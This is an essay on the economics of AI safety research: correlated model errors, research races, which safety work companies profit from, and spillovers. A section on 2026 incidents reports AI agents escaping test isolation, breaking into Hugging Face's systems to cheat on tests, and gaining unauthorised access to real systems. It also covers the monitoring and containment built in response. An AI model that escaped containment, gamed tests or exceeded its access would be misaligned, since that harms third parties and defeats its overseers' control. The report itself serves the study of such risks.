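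If safety teams use language models (AI systems that produce text) to look for flaws and grade test results, their work may also overlap because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 of these models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors tended to be more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer over 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

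When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. The effect was larger for models from the same company. If a safety team uses a model to grade a weaker one from the same company, the grader may miss errors that both models make.

Forecasting experiments give a rough idea of how little an extra model can add. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The calculation divides the number of forecasters, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Errors can also be highly correlated between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors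 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. By the same formula, the three together have the forecasting power of 1.1 to 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the correlations less certain, and forecasting is a different task from finding flaws.

Part of the overlap may reflect how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if neither meaningfully depends on the other. The comparison researchers choose therefore partly determines how much dependence they find.

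Several safety tests together catch fewer flaws when some flaws are hard for every team to find. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and that each of three teams catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each team then catches 60% of flaws overall. If all flaws were equally hard to find, three independent teams with that success rate would together catch 93.6%. In this example they catch 83%, even if they share no staff, methods or models, because they all tend to miss the hard ones.

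A fourth team with a similar test would raise the total to 88%. A fourth team whose test caught 60% of the hard flaws but only 30% of the easy ones would instead raise it to 93%, even though that test catches 45% of flaws on its own. Dung and Mai recommend choosing research on the same principle, which often means preferring a technique that fails more frequently if it fails in different circumstances from the techniques already in use.

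## Crowding into popular problems and rushing the work

A team that takes an unusual approach often lowers its own chance of success but raises the chance that somebody succeeds. Teams don't face this tradeoff in Tandon's model, because all the research lines look alike and teams overlap only by accident. When researchers can see which lines are more promising, competition affects which lines they choose as well as how many teams join.

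### Approaches that are too alike

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compared the projects that two rivals would choose with the pair that would be best for society. Their result depends on the assumption that society benefits only from the better of the two results, while the winner takes the whole reward. It does not depend on excessive entry or on winners capturing too little of the value they create, because the number of rivals is fixed and, in most of the paper, the winner collects the full social value.

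Suppose two teams are looking for a way to detect deception by AI systems, and finding one is worth $100 million. The standard method has a 50% chance of working, and if both teams use it, they succeed or fail together. An unusual method costs the same and has a 30% chance of working, whether or not the standard one does. If both teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Choice | Chance somebody succeeds | First team expects | Second team expects |
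|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the standard method | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |
| Second team switches to the unusual one | 65% | $42.5 million | $22.5 million |

Switching would add $15 million to the expected social value, but the second team would lose $2.5 million and its rival would gain $17.5 million. The second team therefore stays with the standard method, and would switch only if the unusual one had more than a one in three chance of working. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

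They also found that rivals often take too much risk. In their example, one firm's product will have a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely, and the other firm can choose the same range or a range from 3 to 6. If a product's quality is also its value, choosing the wider range raises the second firm's expected reward by 0.28 and the expected value to society by 0.22. The second firm gains more than society because part of its gain comes at the expense of the first firm, which is now less likely to win when its product turns out well. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the second firm will choose it even though society will be worse off.

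Competition does not always make research too uniform. In the deception example, if two successful teams would compete away all their profits, neither would earn anything from a shared success, so the second team would switch. This fits Letina's finding that fiercer competition increases the variety of approaches, which in that model can be too low, optimal or too high. Dasgupta and Maskin set aside independent confirmation of a discovery, so their argument does not apply to a second safety test meant to check the first.

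### Projects that are too quick

Competition can also draw firms towards easy discoveries even when harder ones would be worth more, as Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation*. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the problem with a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment drug worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because each reduces the need for the other. Finding the vaccine first therefore yields 13 in total, while finding the drug first yields 11.

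To see why firms might start with the drug, suppose two firms each have an arrival rate of 0.2 a year for the vaccine and 0.5 for the drug. The discount rate is 5%, and after the first discovery both firms work on whichever remains. The table shows what a firm can expect to earn.

| Firm's choice | If its rival starts with the vaccine | If its rival starts with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the vaccine | 5.71 | 4.53 |
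| Start with the drug | 5.86 | 4.97 |

Each firm does better by starting with the drug, whatever its rival does. Both therefore start with the drug and get 4.97 each, instead of the 5.71 each would get if both worked on the vaccine. A firm with no rivals would start with the vaccine. More rivals make the drug more attractive, because each firm is less likely to make the later discovery and so cares more about winning something now. If everyone else is working on the vaccine, switching to the drug raises a firm's expected reward by 3% with two firms and by 27% with ten.

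In this example, inventors capture the full value of their discoveries, so the bias comes entirely from racing. Bryan and Lemus also describe a bias towards difficult inventions when firms can keep more of the value of those inventions. A firm may prefer a hard method worth $12 million to an easy one worth $20 million if it keeps $6 million from the hard method and only $2 million from the easy one. Whether competition steers firms towards research that is too easy or too hard can therefore depend on who captures the benefits.

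Bryan and colleagues applied their model to the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before large government subsidies for vaccines could have much effect. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines in the best allocation. Most of this gap disappears when they assume that firms capture the full value of their inventions, and they attribute the rest to racing. The estimate relies on their model of how firms choose projects, since nobody observed the best allocation.

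Bigger rewards for everything in a field do not solve the problem and may worsen it by attracting more competitors. Bryan and Lemus argue that a good policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A prize for the drug, for instance, should reflect how much the drug delays the vaccine and reduces its value. In an earlier abstract of their paper, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they warn that patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy at all.

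Non-profits can contribute to this kind of racing even when they choose the right project themselves. Bryan and colleagues note that when a large non-profit works on the harder problem, companies may turn to short-term solutions because they have less hope of solving it first. A non-profit that takes on a difficult safety problem could have the same effect, although this matters less if companies would never have worked on that problem anyway.

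### Problems that are too popular

Because researchers are often scarce, *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) assumes a fixed number of them, so when more join one problem, fewer are left for the others. That assumption is probably realistic for AI safety over a year or two, since training experienced researchers takes time. The model also lets inventors capture the full social value of their inventions, so the misallocation arises only because newcomers ignore what they take from others, as in the fishing example.

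Suppose 11 teams each choose between a popular problem worth $400 million and a neglected one worth $100 million. Each team has an arrival rate of 0.5 a year on either problem, the deadline is about a year away on average (ρ is 1), and teams do not switch after choosing. The race formula given earlier gives these results.

| Division of teams | Teams on the popular problem | Teams on the neglected problem | Total expected value |
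|---|---|---|---|
| Each team chooses for itself | 10 | 1 | $367 million |
| Best for society | 8 | 3 | $380 million |

With ten teams on the popular problem and one on the neglected problem, every team expects to earn $33 million, so nobody has a reason to move. But the tenth team on the popular problem adds only $6 million to the total value. If it moved to the neglected problem, it would add $17 million, though its own expected reward would fall to $25 million.

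Hopenhayn and Squintani find a stronger bias when researchers can return to an unsolved problem later. In their example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a three in eight chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a one in two chance between them. Over a single period, the expected value to society is 1.5 whether both work on the valuable problem or they take one each. Over two periods, splitting up at first is slightly better for society (2.55 compared with 2.50), because both can work on the valuable problem in the second period if it is still unsolved. But a researcher who starts on the smaller problem expects 0.90 instead of 1.25, so both start on the valuable one.

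The paper's rough calculations suggest that the best division of researchers could yield up to about 20% more value than competition does, even when nobody can switch problems. The losses from competition can be much larger when researchers can switch. These figures illustrate the model and don't measure any real field. A problem can also be popular in this model because it is easy or cheap to work on, so the bias towards popular problems includes a bias towards easy results.

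Hopenhayn and Squintani's advice can conflict with Bryan and Lemus's. In Bryan and Lemus's model, researchers can switch problems freely and do not repeat one another's work, so it is best to put everyone on the same problem and move them all to another when it is solved. Researchers should spread out more if they have to build the same tools separately or if switching problems is hard. Many interpretability teams took up a method called the sparse autoencoder at about the same time, but we cannot tell from the number of teams alone whether there were too many.

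### Scientists race for credit

These models mostly describe firms that compete for profit, whereas academic and non-profit researchers compete mainly for credit. Dasgupta and Maskin wrote that in science "priority is the prize". They thought the winner tends to receive all the credit because it is often impossible to tell how far behind the losers were. There are exceptions, such as the structure of DNA, which the biologist Peter Medawar believed Linus Pauling would almost certainly have discovered very soon if James Watson and Francis Crick had not.

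In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how much credit the winner of a research race gets. They used records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Scientists upload a structure before publishing it, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had independently finished the same structure before either result became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

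The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations on average and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The losers still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so these contests were far from winner-take-all. Most of the citation gap came from which journals published the papers, and among papers in the same journal it was only 4%. Losing also affected the scientists' later work, which received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for those at the start of their careers. The outcome was not random, though Hill and Stein found it hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation.

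They also asked 822 structural biologists what would happen if a competitor published first. The scientists were much more pessimistic than the records justified.

| Question | Scientists' estimate | Archive records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after a team submits its paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

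Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations from the scientists' estimates, but 0.6% from the records. People may hurry because they fear losing, even if losing is rare and does less harm than they think.

Sharing credit more evenly should reduce the pressure to hurry, but it can also make teams' approaches more alike. Suppose, in the deception example, that a team that succeeds alone or first earns 100 units of credit, and a team that comes second earns 79. A team then expects 45 units from the standard method and 28 from the unusual one. The unusual method would need a 47% chance of success to attract the second team, compared with 33% with a single fixed reward. This assumes that the second paper's credit does not reduce the winner's, which the citation figures do not establish. If the assumption holds, journals that agree to consider papers from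 losing teams may get more careful work but less variety.

### When racing lowers quality

Scientists can often improve a result by spending longer on it, but waiting makes it more likely that someone else will publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most, and the quality of work is lowest on the most important questions.

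To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using what scientists could have known about the protein in advance, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60% (4 percentage points) more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality scores measure things like how fine a detail the experimental data can show, so they don't depend on a reviewer's opinion or on how interesting the protein is.

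Hill and Stein accounted directly for proteins' complexity, in case promising ones were harder to work on, but this made little difference to the results. They also looked at structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose mission was to cover many different proteins. About 20% of these groups' structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in these groups, as we would expect if competition was partly responsible. The comparison is less convincing if the groups' promising proteins differed from other scientists' in ways that affected quality.

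A survey experiment across several scientific fields gives more direct evidence. Researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they were led to believe that a project was very competitive.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, so the main cost was paying for the work twice. A better structure usually requires an entirely new experiment, and repeating a typical one costs about $120,000. On that basis, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that racing had made worse. Allowing for different replication costs widens the range to $1.5–$8.8 billion.

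### Whether the evidence applies to safety research

Scientists can usually redo a poor protein structure, but a company may already have released a model because of an unreliable safety result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, which a careful test would catch 80% of the time and a rushed test 60% of the time. Rushing then raises the chance of releasing the model with an undetected flaw from 4% to 8%. If such a release would cause $100 million of harm, rushing adds $4 million in expected harm. A better test next year might limit further harm but would not undo the harm already done.

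Rushing can still be the right choice when the release date is fixed. A test that catches 60% of flaws before release may be worth much more than one that catches 80% a month afterwards. Rushing does the most harm when the company would have waited for the careful test, or when it wouldn't have released the model at all without a reassuring result. Publishing early also lets other teams start using the result and looking for mistakes sooner, which the quality scores don't measure.

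The survey results suggest that the pressure to hurry is not limited to structural biology, but the size of the effect could be quite different in alignment. A protein structure has a single right answer, so a second paper on it may add little. Two alignment papers on the same question often use different methods and reach different conclusions, so losing a race could do a team less harm. But careless work is harder for readers to spot in alignment, so a team that rushes may also face fewer consequences.

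Measuring the effect in alignment would be difficult. Hill and Stein needed comparable projects, a way to tell which teams were working on the same thing, and measures of each project's promise before it began and how well the team carried it out. Alignment has no objective quality score like those for protein structures, and citations reflect the topic's importance and the researchers' fame as well as quality. The field also has no archive that records when competing teams finished their work. A paper's date shows when its result became public, which could be months after the team finished.

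Published papers also leave out teams that gave up. Dasgupta and Maskin similarly argued that repeated discoveries understate duplicated effort, because historians rarely record the teams that tried and failed. Hill and Stein could count some projects that never reached a journal, because the teams working on them had already uploaded the structures. An alignment team that drops a project after reading a rival's paper may leave no public record of the months it spent.

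## Which safety results a company can profit from

A company will race for a safety result only if it expects to gain from it. The formulas so far used a single number, g, for the share of a result's value that its discoverer captures. In practice, a company captures that share through several channels, whose strength varies greatly with the kind of safety work.

A company can charge more for its product if a safety result improves it, for example by making a model do what customers ask. Safety results can also prevent incidents that would cost the company money, and reduce the damages and fines it would owe if its model harmed someone. Some results allow a company to release a model, either because a law requires certain tests or because the company has promised not to release one without them. Others improve its reputation, which helps it win customers and hire researchers. A company that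 gets a result first, or keeps it secret, also has a head start over its competitors.

Suppose a method for blocking dangerous requests costs $25 million to develop and is worth $100 million to everyone. If the company expects to gain $8 million from extra sales, $6 million from avoided incidents and $6 million from releasing its next model sooner, its total gain is $20 million. That makes g 0.2, and the company will not develop the method because it would lose money. If a law made the company liable for the harm the method prevents, avoiding that liability would be worth another $10 million to the company. This would raise g to 0.3 and make the project profitable, though the method would still be worth $100 million to everyone.

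As in the race models, some of these gains are losses for competitors. If one company's reputation for safety attracts a talented researcher, another company has to do without that researcher.

### How the channels differ between kinds of work

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) groups companies' incentives to do different kinds of safety research under reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting systems. The table applies the finer division above to four kinds of work. Its ratings are rough judgements based partly on the paper's analysis.

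| Channel | Following instructions | Defences against misuse | Interpretability | Theory for future systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | Strong | Weak | Indirect | Very weak |
| Fewer costly incidents | Moderate | Strong | Weak so far | Very weak |
| Lower liability | Moderate | Strong | Weak so far | Very weak |
| Permission to release | Weak | Strong | Weak so far | Very weak |
| Reputation and hiring | Moderate | Moderate | Strong for hiring | Weak |
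| Head start | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Very weak |

Companies profit most from safety research on training models to follow instructions. A language model trained only to predict text tends to continue its input, and reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches it to respond to the request instead. Researchers first developed this technique for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Companies gain this much only from methods that already work. Delaney and colleagues expected them to favour such methods over debate, which is in the same area of research but was still far from practical use.

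Defences against misuse do less for most customers, who never ask for help with a weapon. They benefit a company mainly by preventing incidents, reducing liability and allowing it to release models. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary, so a company can weaken its own, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law. Companies also have good reason to keep their defences secret, since publishing them could help attackers get round them, but competitors must then develop their own.

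A company that needs to pass a safety test gains from a test that satisfies regulators, even if another test would find more flaws. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and that outside testers who depend on the companies for business may do the same. They therefore think it might be worthwhile for governments and philanthropists to support work on testing, regardless of how much companies already do.

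Few customers notice progress in interpretability, but it impresses researchers a company would like to hire. It may also help engineers build better models, and a company that understands its models well would have an advantage if governments required AI decisions to be explainable. But a company might hold back for fear that better methods would bring such rules sooner.

Theory about systems that do not yet exist earns a company little through any of these channels. Such theory includes agent foundations, which seeks precise definitions of concepts such as agency and optimisation, and guaranteed safe AI, which aims for mathematical proof that a system's risk is below some limit. This work does not improve current products, and regulators cannot sensibly demand a proof that nobody knows how to produce. But a low private return does not mean the social return is high. The Machine Intelligence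 Research Institute, historically one of the main proponents of agent foundations, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

Some research may even cost a company money. To study a dangerous trait such as deceptiveness, researchers sometimes build a simple AI system that has it. They call such systems model organisms of misalignment, by analogy with laboratory mice. Delaney and colleagues point out that this work may alarm the public and encourage regulation. A court may also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger.

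### What companies published

Delaney and colleagues also counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a large preprint archive for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read the titles and abstracts, assigned each paper to the best-fitting category, and used a language model to check their choices. They found 80 papers. An earlier version of the study had 61 because errors in the code had excluded relevant ones.

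| Approach | Papers | Expected change in companies' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little increase |
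| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little increase |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little increase |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Some increase |

Nine approaches had at least one paper, and the top four accounted for 69 of the 80. Multi-agent safety, which had none, deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little incentive to study it, because it may be unclear whose system was to blame. Control, the other approach with no papers, tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising.

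Incentives do not fully explain why interpretability came second, since its benefits to a company are mostly indirect. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the company's values and history. They left values out of their analysis of incentives, although concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three companies.

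The count was also incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy called the data noisy. He estimated that it left out about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work, and he found two papers that seemed mislabeled. A researcher on the study replied that those labels came from a preliminary automatic sorting, which the team later corrected. He agreed that the search had missed papers, because their titles lacked the right words and the company's website did not link to them. Conmy also objected that the study counted some of Anthropic's short research updates but not blog posts of similar quality from Google DeepMind. The large gap between the top four categories and the rest would probably remain if these problems were fixed, but comparisons between companies are much less reliable.

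A newer count, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers, up to 2025. Finke used a language model to classify each one as safety work or not, based on its title. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, where much of the company's safety work appears, so some of the fall may reflect where Anthropic publishes. Google DeepMind's share is also hard to compare with the others, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models.

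Neither count measures spending or effort, because a paper may take two people a month or thirty people a year, and companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Many researchers elsewhere may also be working on a topic that companies neglect. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on control outside the companies, wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post that outside research had probably contributed more to safety in total than research inside the companies.

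### Who pays when one company builds the model and others use it

Many businesses use AI models that another company built, so the company that could make a model safer may not be the one that suffers when the model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Travel agencies, for example, might all use the same model to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost.

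The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much further training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. The provider's training helps every firm, but a firm's own training helps only that firm. More training always reduces accidents, though each extra dollar reduces them by less than the one before.

Firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. With three firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 is unrelated and 1 is identical), a safety improvement that earns one firm $5 million costs its rivals a combined $2 million. With ten such firms, an improvement that earns one firm $4 million costs its rivals a combined $3 million.

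The table shows how far firms' safety training departs from two ideals in these examples. The figures hold if doubling the training halves the avoidable cost of accidents and the provider does not do so much that the firms stop training. Market welfare is the industry's profit plus the value customers get from the products beyond what they pay.

| Number of firms | Compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises market welfare |
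|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% more | 9% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 3% more |

The three firms spend more than is best for them as a group, but less than is best once we count their customers' gains. Neither comparison includes the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Including that harm often raises the best level of safety, but not always, because cheaper and safer products also sell more, and some accidents may happen however much training a firm does.

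The provider may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose three firms would each spend $10 million on safety training that the provider could do for all of them for $20 million. This would save the firms $30 million, but the provider bargains over fees after it has spent the money, and the firms have no reason to hand over everything they save. If it can get half, it receives $15 million and loses $5 million, so it leaves the training to the firms. Together they spend $10 million more than the provider would have. With five firms, the provider would receive $25 million and do the training itself.

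All three firms would be better off if they could agree in advance to pay the provider's costs. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy could help, and a moderate minimum standard for the provider can also raise the industry's profits. But if the provider does so much training that the firms do none of their own, strong competition between them can push the provider's spending above, rather than below, the level that maximises industry profit.

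Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase safety spending. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's safety spending changes. Additional liability increases spending when training can prevent most accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which can reduce spending if many accidents are unavoidable.

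Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that the model changes their costs only slightly. He considers everyday failures, such as offensive or unqualified answers, and leaves out catastrophic risks. His results suggest why a chatbot's politeness may get plenty of attention from the businesses that use it, while improvements that would benefit all of them get too little.

### How the 2026 incidents changed the incentives

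A company's incentive to work on a safety problem can change quickly. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents that the company was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, the earliest in April.

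OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company tightened the isolation of its research systems and prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure ones. It also expanded automated monitoring of its models, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

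Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports similar changes. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. It built a detector that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and extended monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents. But its largest reported transfer of staff began in early April, before any of the incidents became public. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished this work by early summer.

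The incidents were only part of the reason for the changes. Anthropic had concluded by April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It was also preparing for Astra, a model whose hacking abilities might reach the most serious level in its safety framework.

An incident can increase a company's safety spending by making the company bear more of the harm it causes, which raises appropriability (g), or by showing that harm is more likely than the company thought, which does not. Suppose a company's agents have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and better containment would prevent it. The containment is worth $100 million to everyone combined. If the company would bear only $50 million of the harm, containment is worth $5 million to it and g is 0.05. If courts,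 customers and regulators would make it bear $400 million, containment is worth $40 million to it and g is 0.4. But if the company only learns that the chance is 20%, containment becomes twice as valuable both to the company and to everyone combined, so g does not change.

The July break-ins probably both showed that agents could do things many people had thought unlikely and made failures more damaging for the companies. OpenAI had to delay its research until it could contain its models, and Anthropic faced questions from Congress. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to notice its earliest incident. It also noted that Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, so OpenAI's disclosure helped a competitor find a problem.

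These changes also affect how we should read the 2024 forecasts. Delaney and colleagues counted no company papers on control, but two years later OpenAI was devoting substantial computing power to monitoring models that might act against its wishes. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, to find out whether this could produce the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Building such a "model organism" of misalignment had seemed commercially unattractive, but Anthropic now had a damaging failure to explain.

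More spending on containment does not mean more spending on every kind of safety work. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. This may weaken independent scrutiny, or it may bring the people who assess risks closer to those who can reduce them.

### What companies are likely to repeat or neglect

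The economic models predict that companies will repeat each other's work when several of them can each capture much of a result's value (more than about 40% in the earlier example of teams choosing blindly) and have reason to keep the result secret. Training AI models to follow instructions, defending against misuse and containing a company's own agents are the kinds of safety work most likely to be repeated.

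OpenAI and Anthropic built new monitoring systems and strengthened their isolation in the same summer. Each company has its own computer systems to protect, so some of this duplication was unavoidable, and a second monitor may catch what the first misses. But both companies could use the same list of escape methods or the same technique for training a detector. They did share some information. Anthropic published the practices it now asks outside testers to follow, and Anthropic's simulations used details that OpenAI had made public.

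Interpretability is harder to classify. How much it helps a company hire depends partly on publishing the results. Publication reduces secret duplication, but it may attract too many researchers to topics that produce impressive papers.

Companies are more likely to neglect theory for future systems, harm from interactions between different companies' agents, and strict tests that their own models might fail. In Tsoy's economic model, they are also more likely to neglect improvements that mostly benefit the businesses using an AI model. Companies may also neglect a danger until it causes an expensive incident, as the shift towards containment suggests.

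Waiting for an incident is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe, and liability cannot fully make up for this, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could reduce the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. That reduction would be worth $50 billion to society but at most $500 million to the company's owners, so g could not exceed 0.01. The company might still pay for a large research programme, but if it considered only its owners' money, it would stop long before further work stopped being worthwhile for society.

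## Shared safety knowledge, free riding and substitution

The share of a safety result's value that a company captures also depends on whether its competitors can use the result. Sharing the result increases its total value but reduces the discoverer's share. If a competitor or a charity will supply the same knowledge for free, a company has less reason to pay for its own research.

### Secrecy wastes research and sharing discourages it

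Suppose three companies each buy safety research at $1 million a unit. S units of usable knowledge are worth 10 ln(1 + S) million dollars to a company, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The first is worth $6.9 million, the ninth $1.05 million and the tenth $0.95 million, so a company wants nine units.

Each company's knowledge, S, is the research it buys, s, plus a share β (the spillover) of what each of its two rivals buys. If all three buy the same amount, S = s(1 + 2β). Each company stops buying when S reaches nine, so each buys 9/(1 + 2β) units. In the table, the combined surplus is what the knowledge is worth to the three companies minus what they pay for it.

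| | No sharing (β = 0) | Half shared (β = 0.5) | Full sharing (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units each company buys | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Units bought in total | 27 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Knowledge each company has | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Combined surplus | $42.1 million | $55.6 million | $60.1 million |
| Best total for the three companies | 27 | 28.5 | 29 |
| Combined surplus at the best total | $42.1 million | $61.4 million | $73.0 million |

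Under secrecy, each of the three companies buys nine units, and if they all study the same things, 18 of the 27 are duplicates. Under full sharing, they pay for the nine units only once, but nobody buys a tenth. It would cost its buyer $1 million and bring that buyer $0.95 million, although it would be worth $2.9 million to the three companies together. Their combined gain would be greatest at 29 units.

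In this example, the duplication caused by secrecy costs more than the free riding caused by sharing. Moving from secrecy to full sharing raises the combined surplus by $18 million, and ending the free riding would add another $13 million. Sharing never leaves a company knowing less, because each company adds to whatever it receives until it has nine units.

Under full sharing, the total also doesn't depend on who pays. One company could buy all nine units while the others buy none, so each has a reason to wait for another to start.

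Some research can't be funded in small increments. As in the opening case, no company will pay alone for a project that costs more than the results are worth to it, even if the three companies together would gain. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because of its large upfront costs and spillovers. He contrasts it with marginal improvements to established techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies have pursued extensively.

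Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, suggests requiring AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that they own jointly. This insurer would gain from safety research at every company it covered. But he accepts that it would not fund speculative new ways of building AI systems unrelated to its customers' existing products.

### Harm to people outside the companies

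The best total in the table counts only the companies' own gains. Suppose each company's knowledge also prevents 20 ln(1 + S) million dollars of harm to outsiders, twice what the knowledge is worth to the company. Under full sharing, the best total rises from 29 units to 89. The companies still buy nine, because they receive none of the additional benefit.

A company that keeps its research secret captures a third of the value of an extra unit (its appropriability, g). If it shares everything, it captures only a ninth, because two other companies and the outsiders they affect also benefit. Making each company liable for half the harm to outsiders would double its stake and raise the knowledge it wants from nine units to 19, a large improvement but still far short of 89.

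### Spence's case for keeping spillovers

Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, studied the same trade-off for firms whose research lowers their production costs. In his model, as here, each firm's knowledge is its own research plus a share of everyone else's. He found that spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research but also lower the industry's total cost of reaching a given level of knowledge. In the example, giving every company nine units of knowledge costs $27 million under secrecy and $9 million under full sharing.

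Helping companies keep their results secret may therefore be the wrong way to strengthen their incentives. Spence's alternative was to let knowledge spread and restore the incentive with a subsidy. If the three companies share everything, a subsidy covering two thirds of the cost of each unit would lead them to buy 29. If they share half their results, the right subsidy is one half, and if they share nothing, it is zero, because no company's research then benefits the others. Counting the harm to outsiders raises the right subsidy under full sharing to eight ninths.

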